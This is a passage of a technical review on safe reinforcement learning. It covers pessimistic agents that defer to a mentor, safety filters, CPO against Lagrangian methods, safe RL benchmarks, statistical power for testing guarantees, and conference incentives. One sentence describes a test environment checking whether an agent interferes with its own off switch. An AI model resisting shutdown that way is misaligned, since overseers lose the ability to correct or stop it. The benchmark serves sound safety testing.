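A mentor can tell the agent which button to press. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable worlds until they make up a fixed share of the total, such as 95%. It then prefers the policy that does best in the worst of them:

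$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of worlds that make up the share $\beta$, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. An agent this pessimistic has little reason to try anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor act instead. It is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's worst-case estimate.

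Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that hasn't happened before. This second guarantee covers any event in a class whose complexity the designer chooses, so nobody has to list the possible disasters. It doesn't cover a disaster that the mentor has already caused.

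The proofs assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one. If the list contains every computable world, this assumes very little, but the calculations become intractable. A shorter list is easier to compute with but may leave out the true world. Cohen and Hutter accept intractable calculations to get their result and hope that it will still hold for approximations used in practice.

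At least one team has programmed such an approximation. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a group of five, with Cohen as research mentor, who trained an agent that is pessimistic about unknown situations and has access to a safe mentor. Their code, *Pessimistic Agents*, replaces the list of worlds with a range of plausible values for each entry in a Q-learning table. This makes the agent practical to run, but Cohen and Hutter's proofs cover the original agent and don't automatically apply to the new one.

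Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, rather than requiring a list of worlds. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on a medical scan usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. Formally, they assume that following the mentor's advice for state $s'$ in state $s$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

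The agent first works out what it would do on its own, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that situation is further from the current one than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the agent asks less and less often. An earlier paper that Plaut co-wrote, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt only with safety. It shows that the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the run gets longer, which is a stronger result than the average per step going to zero.

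The drawback is again dimension. For states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, the bound on how often the agent asks a question falls below one step in ten after $10^{2n+2}$ steps. For a pendulum, described by two numbers ($n = 2$), that is a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps per second. For a quadrotor, described by ten, it is $10^{22}$ steps, or about 30 trillion years. The agent may ask far less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

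Plaut and colleagues say that earlier regret guarantees for agents with a mentor, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, required a finite number of states, and that the regret bounds grew in proportion to that number. With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask the mentor about every one, which is impossible if it never sees the same state twice.

The agent must also be able to measure similarity, and Plaut and colleagues admit that recognizing an unfamiliar situation is "far from trivial". *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explored asking for help when familiarity is misleading. The agents had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards.

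Having a mentor available at every step takes a lot of that person's time. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that asks a person only between episodes, and only whether particular actions were safe. SABRE keeps every candidate safety rule that is consistent with the answers so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe under all of those rules, and otherwise falls back on a known safe policy, such as standing still. It never takes an unsafe action as long as the true rule is among the candidates. SABRE also needs an RL algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given, and standard deep RL algorithms have no such proof.

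### Who could supply the missing knowledge?

No method needs everything in the table below, but each needs at least one of the items.

| What somebody must supply | Who could supply it | What goes wrong if it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A model that covers all relevant behaviour of the machine | An engineer with the machine's equations and test recordings | The filter approves actions that lead to harm |
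| An invariant set, or a backup policy with a small certified region | A control engineer | The machine can reach a state with no safe action left |
| Bounds on measurement error | The maker of the sensors or vision system | The filter checks a state the machine isn't in |
| Smoothness constants | An engineer, from the physics of the machine | Dangerous states can lie between the points that passed |
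| Reliable error bars for a learned model | A statistician, through the choice of Gaussian process and noise level | The agent trusts predictions that are wrong |
| A safe starting policy | The maker of an existing controller, or a team with a simulator | The agent can cause harm before it has learned anything |
| A list of worlds or safety rules that includes the true one | The algorithm's designer | The agent can rule out a danger that is real |
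| A competent mentor | A trained operator | The agent copies the mentor's mistakes |
| A measure of similarity between situations | The designer, or a separate learning system | The agent doesn't ask for help when it should |

An engineer can check some of these items in advance. For example, they can easily measure how far a car travels under full braking on a wet floor. Smoothness constants are harder to check, because no finite set of measurements can rule out an abrupt change between two of them. An engineer usually cannot confirm that a list of worlds contains the true one.

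A safe starting policy is often the easiest requirement to meet. Wendl and colleagues got one for their remote-controlled race car first by training in a simulator built from the car's physics, and later by learning from recordings of expert driving.

Schoellig and colleagues' review of learning-based control describes what each family of methods requires and guarantees. Model-free RL needs little beyond a reward and a definition of the states and actions, and has no built-in guarantee. Gaussian-process methods need a prior guess at the machine's behaviour, a description of how smoothly that behaviour varies, and a noise model. They can then keep within constraints with a stated probability.

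A company that already runs a machine may have several of the things a guarantee requires, such as a working controller, years of recordings and staff who know how the machine fails. A researcher who wants to compare ten algorithms on a new simulated robot starts with none of these. That researcher needs only a cost signal to use a Lagrangian method, but a safety filter could take weeks of work on the model before the first training run.

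## Why did the benchmarks not test the guarantees?

A researcher without a machine to model can still test a guarantee on a shared benchmark, if the benchmark includes everything the theorem assumes. Several groups have published safe RL benchmarks since 2017, but they built most of them to compare deep RL algorithms. For most of the guarantees described so far, either the algorithm can't run on these benchmarks or the guarantee can't fail on them.

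### Separate tests for separate papers

Until 2019, researchers mostly invented their own tasks and scoring methods. Ray and colleagues report that some groups compared learning curves by eye and preferred the algorithm whose cost had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training. Readers could not directly compare results scored in such different ways.

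The main shared alternative was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which provides small grid environments for eight safety problems, such as whether an agent interferes with its own off switch. Only one environment, island navigation, concerns safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, and if it touches the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The robot observes its distance to the nearest water at every step and must keep that distance above zero, even while it is learning.

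This environment suited theorists quite well. Leike and colleagues took its definition of safety from the paper on SafeMDP, a Gaussian process algorithm for exploring an MDP. The grids have at most 100 cells. Each move changes the distance to the water by at most one, so the smoothness constant, which an engineer normally has to estimate, is known exactly.

But Leike and colleagues ran only two general-purpose deep RL algorithms, neither designed to explore safely. They trained each one 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because one of the algorithms was unstable. Discarding runs may be reasonable for comparing typical performance, but a high-probability guarantee limits how often a run goes wrong, and failures would show up in the discarded runs. The score for island navigation was just the reward, with no separate count of broken robots.

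The benchmark runs were too short to test a regret bound. Each run lasted a million steps, which is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. For 100 cells and episodes of that length, the bound for Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP drops below the worst possible regret only after about 6.6 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 to give the field a common set of harder tasks. Its three simulated robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some hazards and one with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards and are for debugging.

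The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Their positions change at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe path. The reward depends only on the task. A separate cost signal is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In the published experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit on the average total cost per episode was 25.

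Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the average reward and average cost per episode at the end of training, as well as the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was exactly at the limit.

They preferred the cost rate to a count of the excess cost because costs below the limit are also harmful. They acknowledged that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The looser measure of constraint violation in regret theory has the same weakness. The robot that swings between two routes along the cliff would get a perfect score on both measures.

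Training lasted 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) for Point and Car, and 100 million steps for Doggo. Each algorithm ran three times in each environment, with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) each time.

### Why the theorems didn't fit

Safety Gym's observations and actions are continuous, so a tabular algorithm would first have to divide them into a grid. Doggo has 12 joint controls, and three settings for each would give 531,441 possible actions in every state. Each state would also have to include the position of every hazard.

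Even if somebody managed this, they could not contradict the regret bounds. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the first term of OptCMDP's bound becomes informative only after more than a million episodes, even for a problem with a single state. The longest runs in the 2019 experiments had 100,000 episodes, so even an algorithm that learned nothing would have satisfied the bound.

Safety filters need a model of the robot and its surroundings. The physics engine behind Safety Gym contains one, but the agent receives only sensor readings, such as acceleration and the distance to nearby objects. A control researcher would have to write down the equations of motion for the robot and for the moving obstacles, called gremlins, and then find an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the robot can be kept inside.

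Some guarantees also depend on a safe starting policy, which Safety Gym doesn't supply. Standing still might be safe for a wheeled robot among fixed hazards, but a gremlin, which is a moving obstacle, could still run into it. Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP requires both a safe starting policy and that policy's expected cost.

The cost limit is a poor test of hard guarantees because it allows 25 unsafe steps per episode. One collision in 10 million steps would disprove a hard guarantee but add only 0.0000001 to the cost rate, too little to see on a graph.

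Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure progress in deep RL on high-dimensional problems, not to test theorems. Joshua Achiam, one of its creators, considers it useful for judging whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude (*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

### The guarantee behind Constrained Policy Optimization

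One algorithm in the 2019 comparison, CPO, did come with a guarantee about every policy used in training.

Before CPO changes its policy, it has to predict the new policy's cost using only data from the current one. It uses the *cost advantage* $A_C(s,a)$, the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy usually would. Averaging this over the states that the current policy visits gives a good prediction for small policy changes. For larger changes, the prediction can be badly wrong because the new policy will visit different states.

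Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on this error that grows with the difference between the two policies. They could then write down an update with a built-in safety margin. The new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] + \beta_k\sqrt{D(\pi,\pi_k)} \;\le\; d$$

As before, $C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost and $d$ is the limit. $D$ is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives less weight to later costs. The third term is the safety margin, and $\beta_k$ is large enough to cover the worst possible error. If the first policy is within the limit, all later ones are too. A similar margin ensures that the reward never falls.

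CPO doesn't use this update. When $\gamma$ is close to 1 the margin becomes so large that the policy would hardly change, so Achiam and colleagues removed the margin and capped the size of each change instead, requiring $D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \kappa$. The guarantee then becomes

$$C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

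If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the limit by up to $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. A single state in which the new policy is much more dangerous than the old one is enough to make the bound useless.

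The program departs further from the proof. It replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, and it estimates all of them from a sample of episodes. It then checks the proposed policy against the sample estimates and shrinks the change if necessary. If no allowed change would bring the cost within the limit, that update only reduces cost, without regard to reward.

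Achiam and colleagues knew that these approximations could cause violations, so they added a different kind of margin, called *cost shaping*. A separate model learns to predict the probability that the agent is about to enter an unsafe state, and the program adds that probability to the cost.

### How Lagrangian methods overtook it

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks of their own. In one, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. The Lagrangian method they compared it with usually ended training within the limit, but often overshot or overcorrected along the way.

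The result on Safety Gym was the opposite. The table shows scores at the end of training relative to PPO. An excess of 1 means that the policy exceeded the cost limit by as much as PPO did. Neither PPO nor TRPO, on which CPO is based, took the cost into account.

| Environments | CPO reward | CPO excess cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian excess cost | TRPO excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
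| All 18 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Point | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Car | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Doggo | 0.55 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.51 |

CPO removed about half of TRPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian version removed nearly all of it. With the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the cost limit by more than PPO did. The robot trained with the Lagrangian method was safe, but mainly because it had hardly learned the task. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field".

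Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. Approximation errors can't be the whole explanation, because Lagrangian methods rely on approximations too. The difference may be that a Lagrangian method carries its weight on cost over from one update to the next, whereas CPO calculates its weight from scratch each time. If CPO's cost predictions are always slightly too low, its weight doesn't build up to correct for them, and the policy can settle above the limit. This is plausible, but the 2019 experiments didn't test it.

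The 2019 version of CPO also lacked cost shaping, which had given the original a safety margin. In the 2017 experiments, shaping made up for almost all of the approximation error, although CPO nearly met the limit without it. The Lagrangian methods didn't have shaping in 2019 either, so the comparison was fair, but CPO might have done better with shaping.

Tuning could also explain some of the gap. Ray and colleagues set each algorithm's parameters by hand and warned that the results were not necessarily the best possible. Bad luck in three runs is a less likely explanation, because the gap was large for all three robots.

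None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes exact updates, discounted costs and an initial policy that is already within the limit. The experiments used approximate updates, undiscounted costs and an initial policy not known to be within the limit. The Safety Gym results did overturn the earlier experimental claim that CPO enforces constraints better than Lagrangian methods.

That result was still useful. Achiam, who co-developed CPO, describes how Safety Gym revealed CPO's limits and changed the direction of his research, which led to the PID Lagrangian method. However, *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still reports that CPO generally outperforms Lagrangian methods, citing the 2017 CPO paper. The theory also remains in use, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO and its worst-case bound.

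### A benchmark with equations

Control researchers could do little with Safety Gym, so a group in Toronto made *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that supplies a model. It simulates three machines: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The algorithm has to keep the machine steady or make it follow a path.

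The software gives the algorithm the machine's equations of motion in a form that it can differentiate and use for planning. For the simplest quadrotor, the equation is

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T}{m} - g$$

where $\ddot z$ is the upward acceleration, $T$ the thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Constraints apply to the state and the control input at every step, instead of to an expected total. A user can, for example, set a ceiling and record every time the quadrotor goes above it.

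Users can also make the model wrong on purpose by varying the mass, adding noise to the sensors or pushing the machine with a simulated gust of wind. This lets them test the assumption on which hard guarantees depend most. Yuan and colleagues knew of no earlier environment with the standard RL interface that gave the learning agent prior knowledge of the machine's equations.

The benchmark is less helpful to regret theorists. The states are continuous, and the largest machine has six state variables. A textbook method gives the exact optimum for a linear machine with a quadratic cost and no constraints, but with constraints, the user generally has to find the optimum another way.

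### Faster and larger benchmarks

The successor to Safety Gym was *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a safe RL benchmark from Peking University. It combines navigation tasks like Safety Gym's with tasks in which a walking or running robot must keep to a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous controls.

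Papers that use the same benchmark can still test their algorithms on different problems. *SafeDreamer* (2023) introduced an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings. Its experiments on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks used a modified description of the state to make the model easier to learn, as several earlier papers had done. The change is sensible for this kind of algorithm, but it makes scores harder to compare with those of algorithms that used the original description.

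Sauer (2025), in the master's thesis *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also used Safety-Gymnasium to compare CPO and a Lagrangian method with shields that learn what is unsafe. Which approach was more effective depended on the environment, and the choice of settings had a large effect. Because a learned shield can make mistakes, this comparison did not test the hard guarantees that come with a correct model.

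Two suites from 2025 use other kinds of tasks. HASARD is based on a first-person shooter game and tests whether agents can learn safety from images. SafeOR-Gym consists of problems from operations research, such as planning and scheduling. It may be more promising for theorists, since operations researchers usually write their problems as equations.

CRAX followed in June 2026. It runs the simulation on graphics processors and reaches about a million steps per second on simple tasks, 25 to 180 times the top speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same computer. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe RL methods, not including CPO, for 500 million steps each, and none was best on every task and level. The basic Lagrangian method kept its final cost within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward of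 any safe method in only two. This matches the 2019 pattern, in which safe policies earned modest rewards.

Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only limits on expected cost and no model-based algorithms. They measured violations during training, but called a method safe if its final policy had an average cost below 25.

A theorist checking a regret bound or a high-probability guarantee would want to know the constants in the theorem, such as the number of states or the smoothness of the machine's behaviour. Measuring regret also requires knowing the exact optimum. Testing on a benchmark of adjustable size would show whether performance worsens with size as fast as the theory allows.

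| Benchmark | Known constants | Exact optimum | Adjustable size | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds, 2017 | Yes, from the rules of the grid | Easy to compute | No, the grids are fixed | Easy to count, but not in the score |
| Safety Gym, 2019 | No | No | More hazards, but no control over the number of states | Yes, as an average |
| safe-control-gym, 2021 | Mostly, from the equations | Only in simple cases | No, three machines | Yes, checked at every step |
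| Safety-Gymnasium, 2023 | No | No | Difficulty levels only | Yes, from the cost signal |
| CRAX, 2026 | No | No | Difficulty levels only | Yes, but not in the main ranking |

The newer suites are faster and more varied than the old grids, but theorists can check less on them. This trade-off suits deep RL researchers, who mostly want to know which algorithm performs best on a hard task.

### How many runs does a fair comparison need?

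Ranking algorithms reliably takes a lot of computation, even when there are no theoretical guarantees to test. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that benchmark scores alone can rarely support strong claims about which RL algorithm is better. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments, enough to measure true average performance almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each sample as a normal experiment, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

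With few runs, the intervals missed the true value much more often than the intended 5% of the time. Jordan and colleagues advise against trusting intervals based on fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more. Many highly cited papers used one to five runs. Jordan and colleagues estimate that a proper evaluation would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

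Repeating the 2019 Safety Gym comparison with 100 runs instead of three would require 360 billion simulated steps. The simulation alone would take about seven months at 20,000 steps per second, the upper end of the range Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, or four days at a million steps per second.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten runs because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that. But a narrow interval can still miss the true value. On two of their tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

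Jordan and colleagues recommend adding controlled experiments that answer a specific question about how an algorithm works, often on a small problem where many runs take little compute. In their survey of papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% of the 144 non-theory papers had benchmark comparisons and 35% had controlled experiments of this kind. A test of a guarantee is also a controlled experiment. Its result can be compared with the number in the theorem, so it doesn't have to rank algorithms.

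### A test that a guarantee could fail

A smaller version of the robot beside the cliff can serve as such a test. The grid has three rows and four columns, with two cliff cells between the start and the goal, which leaves ten states. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the limit is 0.05 expected falls per episode. The robot sometimes slips at right angles to its chosen direction. The tester knows the probability of a slip but doesn't give it to the algorithm.

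A safe starting policy is easy to supply. A robot that always pushes left can slip up or down, but it never leaves the first column, so it never falls and its expected cost is zero.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the limit. The tester runs it for 10,000 episodes. The tester knows the slip probability, so a short program can calculate each policy's exact expected cost without waiting to see whether the robot falls. The run fails if any of the 10,000 policies exceeds the limit.

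One failed run doesn't disprove the guarantee, which allows a 5% chance of failure. The tester has to repeat the run with new random numbers and count the failures. The table lists how many failures are needed to reject the guarantee. An algorithm that meets the guarantee has less than a 5% chance of reaching that number.

| Promised failure rate | True failure rate | Runs | Failures needed to reject | Chance of detecting the problem |
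|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3 | 2 | 3% |
| 5% | 10% | 10 | 3 | 7% |
| 5% | 10% | 200 | 16 | 86% |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 6 | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 16 | 85% |

If an algorithm failed twice as often as promised, a tester would almost always miss it with the three runs of the Safety Gym experiments or the ten of CRAX, but would usually catch it with 200.

Doing 200 runs is feasible on such a small grid. An algorithm like OptPess-LP solves a linear programme with about 400 unknowns before each episode. If each one takes a hundredth of a second, the 2 million programmes in 200 runs take less than six hours on one processor.

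OptPess-LP itself would pass without learning anything. By the same calculation as for the larger cliff, it would keep pushing left for tens of billions of episodes before it had enough data to try another policy. The tester should record whether the algorithm ever left its starting policy, and not count the run as a test if it didn't.

Practical variants, which the proofs don't cover, are more interesting to test. For example, dividing OptPess-LP's bonus by 10,000 would cut the wait to about a thousand episodes. Repeating the test with different divisors would show roughly where the failure rate passes 5%, which would help anyone who wanted to use the algorithm. The tester could also run CPO and Lagrangian methods on the same grid for comparison.

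The theorem covers every CMDP that meets its assumptions, and a problem might not show up on an easy grid. The tester should try many slip probabilities and layouts, choose the hardest, and take the final count from new runs on that grid. If the count reused the search runs, a tester who tried 20 grids would expect to reject a sound algorithm about once by chance.

Tests of hard guarantees need to count violations differently, and the safe-control-gym quadrotor that moves only up and down would be good for this. The tester sets the safety filter to assume that the mass is within 10% of a stated value, then picks a true mass in that range and sets a height limit. A single flight above the limit disproves the guarantee or reveals a mistake in the code. Flights that stay below it are weaker evidence, since it takes 299 of them in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under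 1%. The tester can then move the true mass outside the range to find how far outside it must be before the quadrotor exceeds the height limit.

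## How do incentives and research habits keep theorists and deep RL researchers apart?

Checking a guarantee on a grid of ten states takes a few hours of computing, plus the time to program the algorithm. The conferences where theorists publish don't require this check. Deep RL researchers are used to programming algorithms, but they gain little by testing somebody else's theorem on a toy problem. The two groups also want to know different things about an algorithm, so an experiment that satisfies one may not interest the other.

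### What conferences ask of a paper

COLT and ALT are annual conferences on learning theory, and both list reinforcement learning among their topics. COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires authors to include every proof that their results depend on. It says authors are "welcome" to add relevant experiments, but does not require them. ALT's *Call for Papers* for the same year has almost the same sentence about experiments, which begins "Despite the theoretical focus of the conference".

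COLT's page limit may also discourage experiments. The main text can be at most 12 pages and must contain enough of the proof to convince reviewers, who judge the paper mainly on those pages. An experiment in the main text takes space from the proof, and one in the appendix probably has little effect on the decision.

NeurIPS publishes both theory and deep RL. For its 2026 edition, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to choose a contribution type, such as "General" or "Theory", which they could not change after submission. Theory papers may contain experiments, and one of the examples, a well-known 2018 paper on the "neural tangent kernel", has a few illustrative ones. But NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to put correct mathematics first and says a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". A new algorithm need not outperform the best existing methods. Reviewers should weigh the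 paper's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature, so they could accept an assumption that few real machines satisfy if earlier papers made it too.

The instruction about experiments suggests that some reviewers had been marking theory papers down for lacking them, or that the organizers feared they would. But guidelines can't show how individual reviewers behave, and these are more recent than the nine papers discussed earlier, which date from 2016 to 2021.

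NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code if a main contribution depends on an experimental result. An older NeurIPS checklist template asked for full assumptions and complete proofs for theorems, and asked for code under the heading "If you ran experiments". The checklist probably led more people to share code they already had, but a theorist could complete it honestly without writing any.

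Reviewers for CoRL, a conference on robot learning, have very different instructions. CoRL's *Instruction for reviewers* (2026) calls tests on real hardware the strongest evidence for any method aimed at physical robots. CoRL's undated *Instruction for reviews* lists "A generic result on sample complexity" and "A generic RL algorithm" as examples of papers to reject, in both cases because they contain no robotics, so CoRL isn't singling out theory. But a theorist could not satisfy these reviewers by adding a grid world. Even a simulated cheetah or humanoid may not be enough, because the page questions whether such results carry over to real robots.

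Deep RL researchers face their own pressures. In *Towards Deployable RL*, a short critique of the field, Mannor and Tamar (2023) complain that nearly every paper has to stand out on some popular benchmark and that researchers almost never report failures. Chen Tessler, who co-developed the Lagrangian algorithm RCPO, similarly complains in a blog post from about 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, that the field admires record scores and complicated new algorithms, which are easy for reviewers to judge, although simpler methods are more likely to be adopted and often work better.

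Suppose a deep RL researcher programs OptPess-LP and shows that it keeps using its safe starting policy for billions of episodes. The resulting paper has no new theorem and no record score. NeurIPS has a category for negative results but wants them to be surprising and to rest on deeper analysis than a failed experiment. Anyone who has put numbers into the algorithm's formulas would expect this result. The conference's separate track for evaluations and datasets might better suit a careful study of many such algorithms, but such a study would take much more work than testing one.

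### What an experiment costs a theorist

Some of the burdens of running experiments are well documented, but it is much harder to show that they are the reason theorists don't run them.

The most obvious obstacle is time. Zhou and colleagues' study of code release mentioned the extra work of preparing software for other people. Testing a theory on realistic tasks can take far more work. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan compared theoretical bounds with the performance of deep RL on 155 tasks. To compute the bounds, they had to list every state of every task, which they describe as a massive engineering challenge.

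Zhou and colleagues also mentioned the risk that published code contains mistakes. A bug in an illustrative experiment wouldn't affect a proof, but it could embarrass the author and make readers doubt the rest of the paper.

A new algorithm may also lose to a simple one, as CPO did to Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym. This can happen even after publication. Castro recalls that SimPLe, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little experience, was reported to beat an older algorithm called Rainbow. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly and found that it was significantly stronger. Tessler similarly found that TD3, a fairly simple algorithm that had failed completely on a simulated humanoid in earlier tests, matched more complicated methods after a little tuning.

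Theorists may be especially exposed to this risk. Mannor and Tamar point out that benchmark scores depend on the implementer's tuning skill and the size of the neural network as well as the algorithm. A theorist with one student and a laptop is at a disadvantage against an industrial laboratory.

| Cost | What is documented | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Preparing code takes extra work, and testing bounds on realistic tasks takes a great deal | That lack of time stops theorists from running even a small grid world |
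| Faulty code | Zhou and colleagues list it as a risk of releasing code | That it worries safe RL theorists in particular |
| Losing to a simple baseline | It happened to CPO and SimPLe | That theorists leave out experiments to avoid it |

Researchers' incentives make the inferences in the last column plausible. If reviewers will accept a theorem without an experiment, a good experimental result adds little to the paper's chances of acceptance, and a bad one could hurt them. Some theorists still run experiments. Müller and colleagues tested their damped Lagrangian algorithm on a five-state problem and reported that the undamped versions did better on the weaker measure of regret.

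### AI makes theorems cheaper

AI has recently reduced the work needed to write a theory paper. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it significantly easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why it matters. In August 2026, the theorist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences, were becoming more frequent.

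STOC received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, but the public list of submissions still has 1,665.

These figures don't show how much safe RL theory people are writing, because STOC is a general theory venue. Its call for papers covers more than a dozen topics, including learning theory, cryptography, quantum computing and graph algorithms. Submissions have also grown outside theory. According to STOC, submissions to ICLR, where most papers report experiments, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

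STOC's other new rules are meant to ensure that authors understand their results. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors don't have to say whether anyone has run the algorithm, which is unsurprising because many STOC results are about what computers can't do.

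AI tools that make proofs easier to write could leave more algorithms untested from now on, if new ones appear faster than people test them, but they can't explain why nobody ran an algorithm from 2020. AI tools also write code, which is making tests easier, though authors may still skip them if reviewers give no credit for testing.

### Worst cases and average scores

Theorists and deep RL researchers also differ in what they mean by a good algorithm. A theorist typically considers every MDP $M$ in some class $\mathcal{M}$, and looks for the algorithm that needs the fewest steps $N$ on the hardest one:

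$$\min_{\text{Alg}}\; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; N(\text{Alg}, M)$$

A deep RL researcher picks $m$ benchmark tasks and compares average scores:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Score}(\text{Alg}, M_i)$$

A branching path shows how far apart the answers can be. The agent turns left or right at each of 20 forks, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible routes. Only one route ends in a reward, and the agent learns nothing along the way about which one it is. It has to try routes one at a time, which takes about half a million attempts on average. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a theorist's blog post about open problems, uses a hidden reward like this as its standard example of a hard task.

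Now suppose the agent receives a point for every correct turn until it makes a mistake. Each failed attempt reveals at least one more correct turn, so the agent needs at most 20 attempts to learn the whole route. The numbers of states, actions and steps haven't changed. A bound that depends only on those numbers has to hold for both versions, so it can't be lower than the hard version requires.

Deep RL researchers have little use for the hard version of a task, because they can't tell which algorithm is best if every one fails. The worst case is more useful to study when safety is at stake. A designer can't choose the floors a robot will walk on, and a high average score across ten floors doesn't guarantee that it won't fall on an eleventh.

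Tessler also questions whether regret is the right thing for theorists to measure. Regret adds up all the reward lost while learning, but most agents train in a confined setting, where only their final performance matters. This objection is weaker for safe RL on a real machine, where harm during training matters too, but it still applies when the agent trains in a simulator, as most deep RL agents do.

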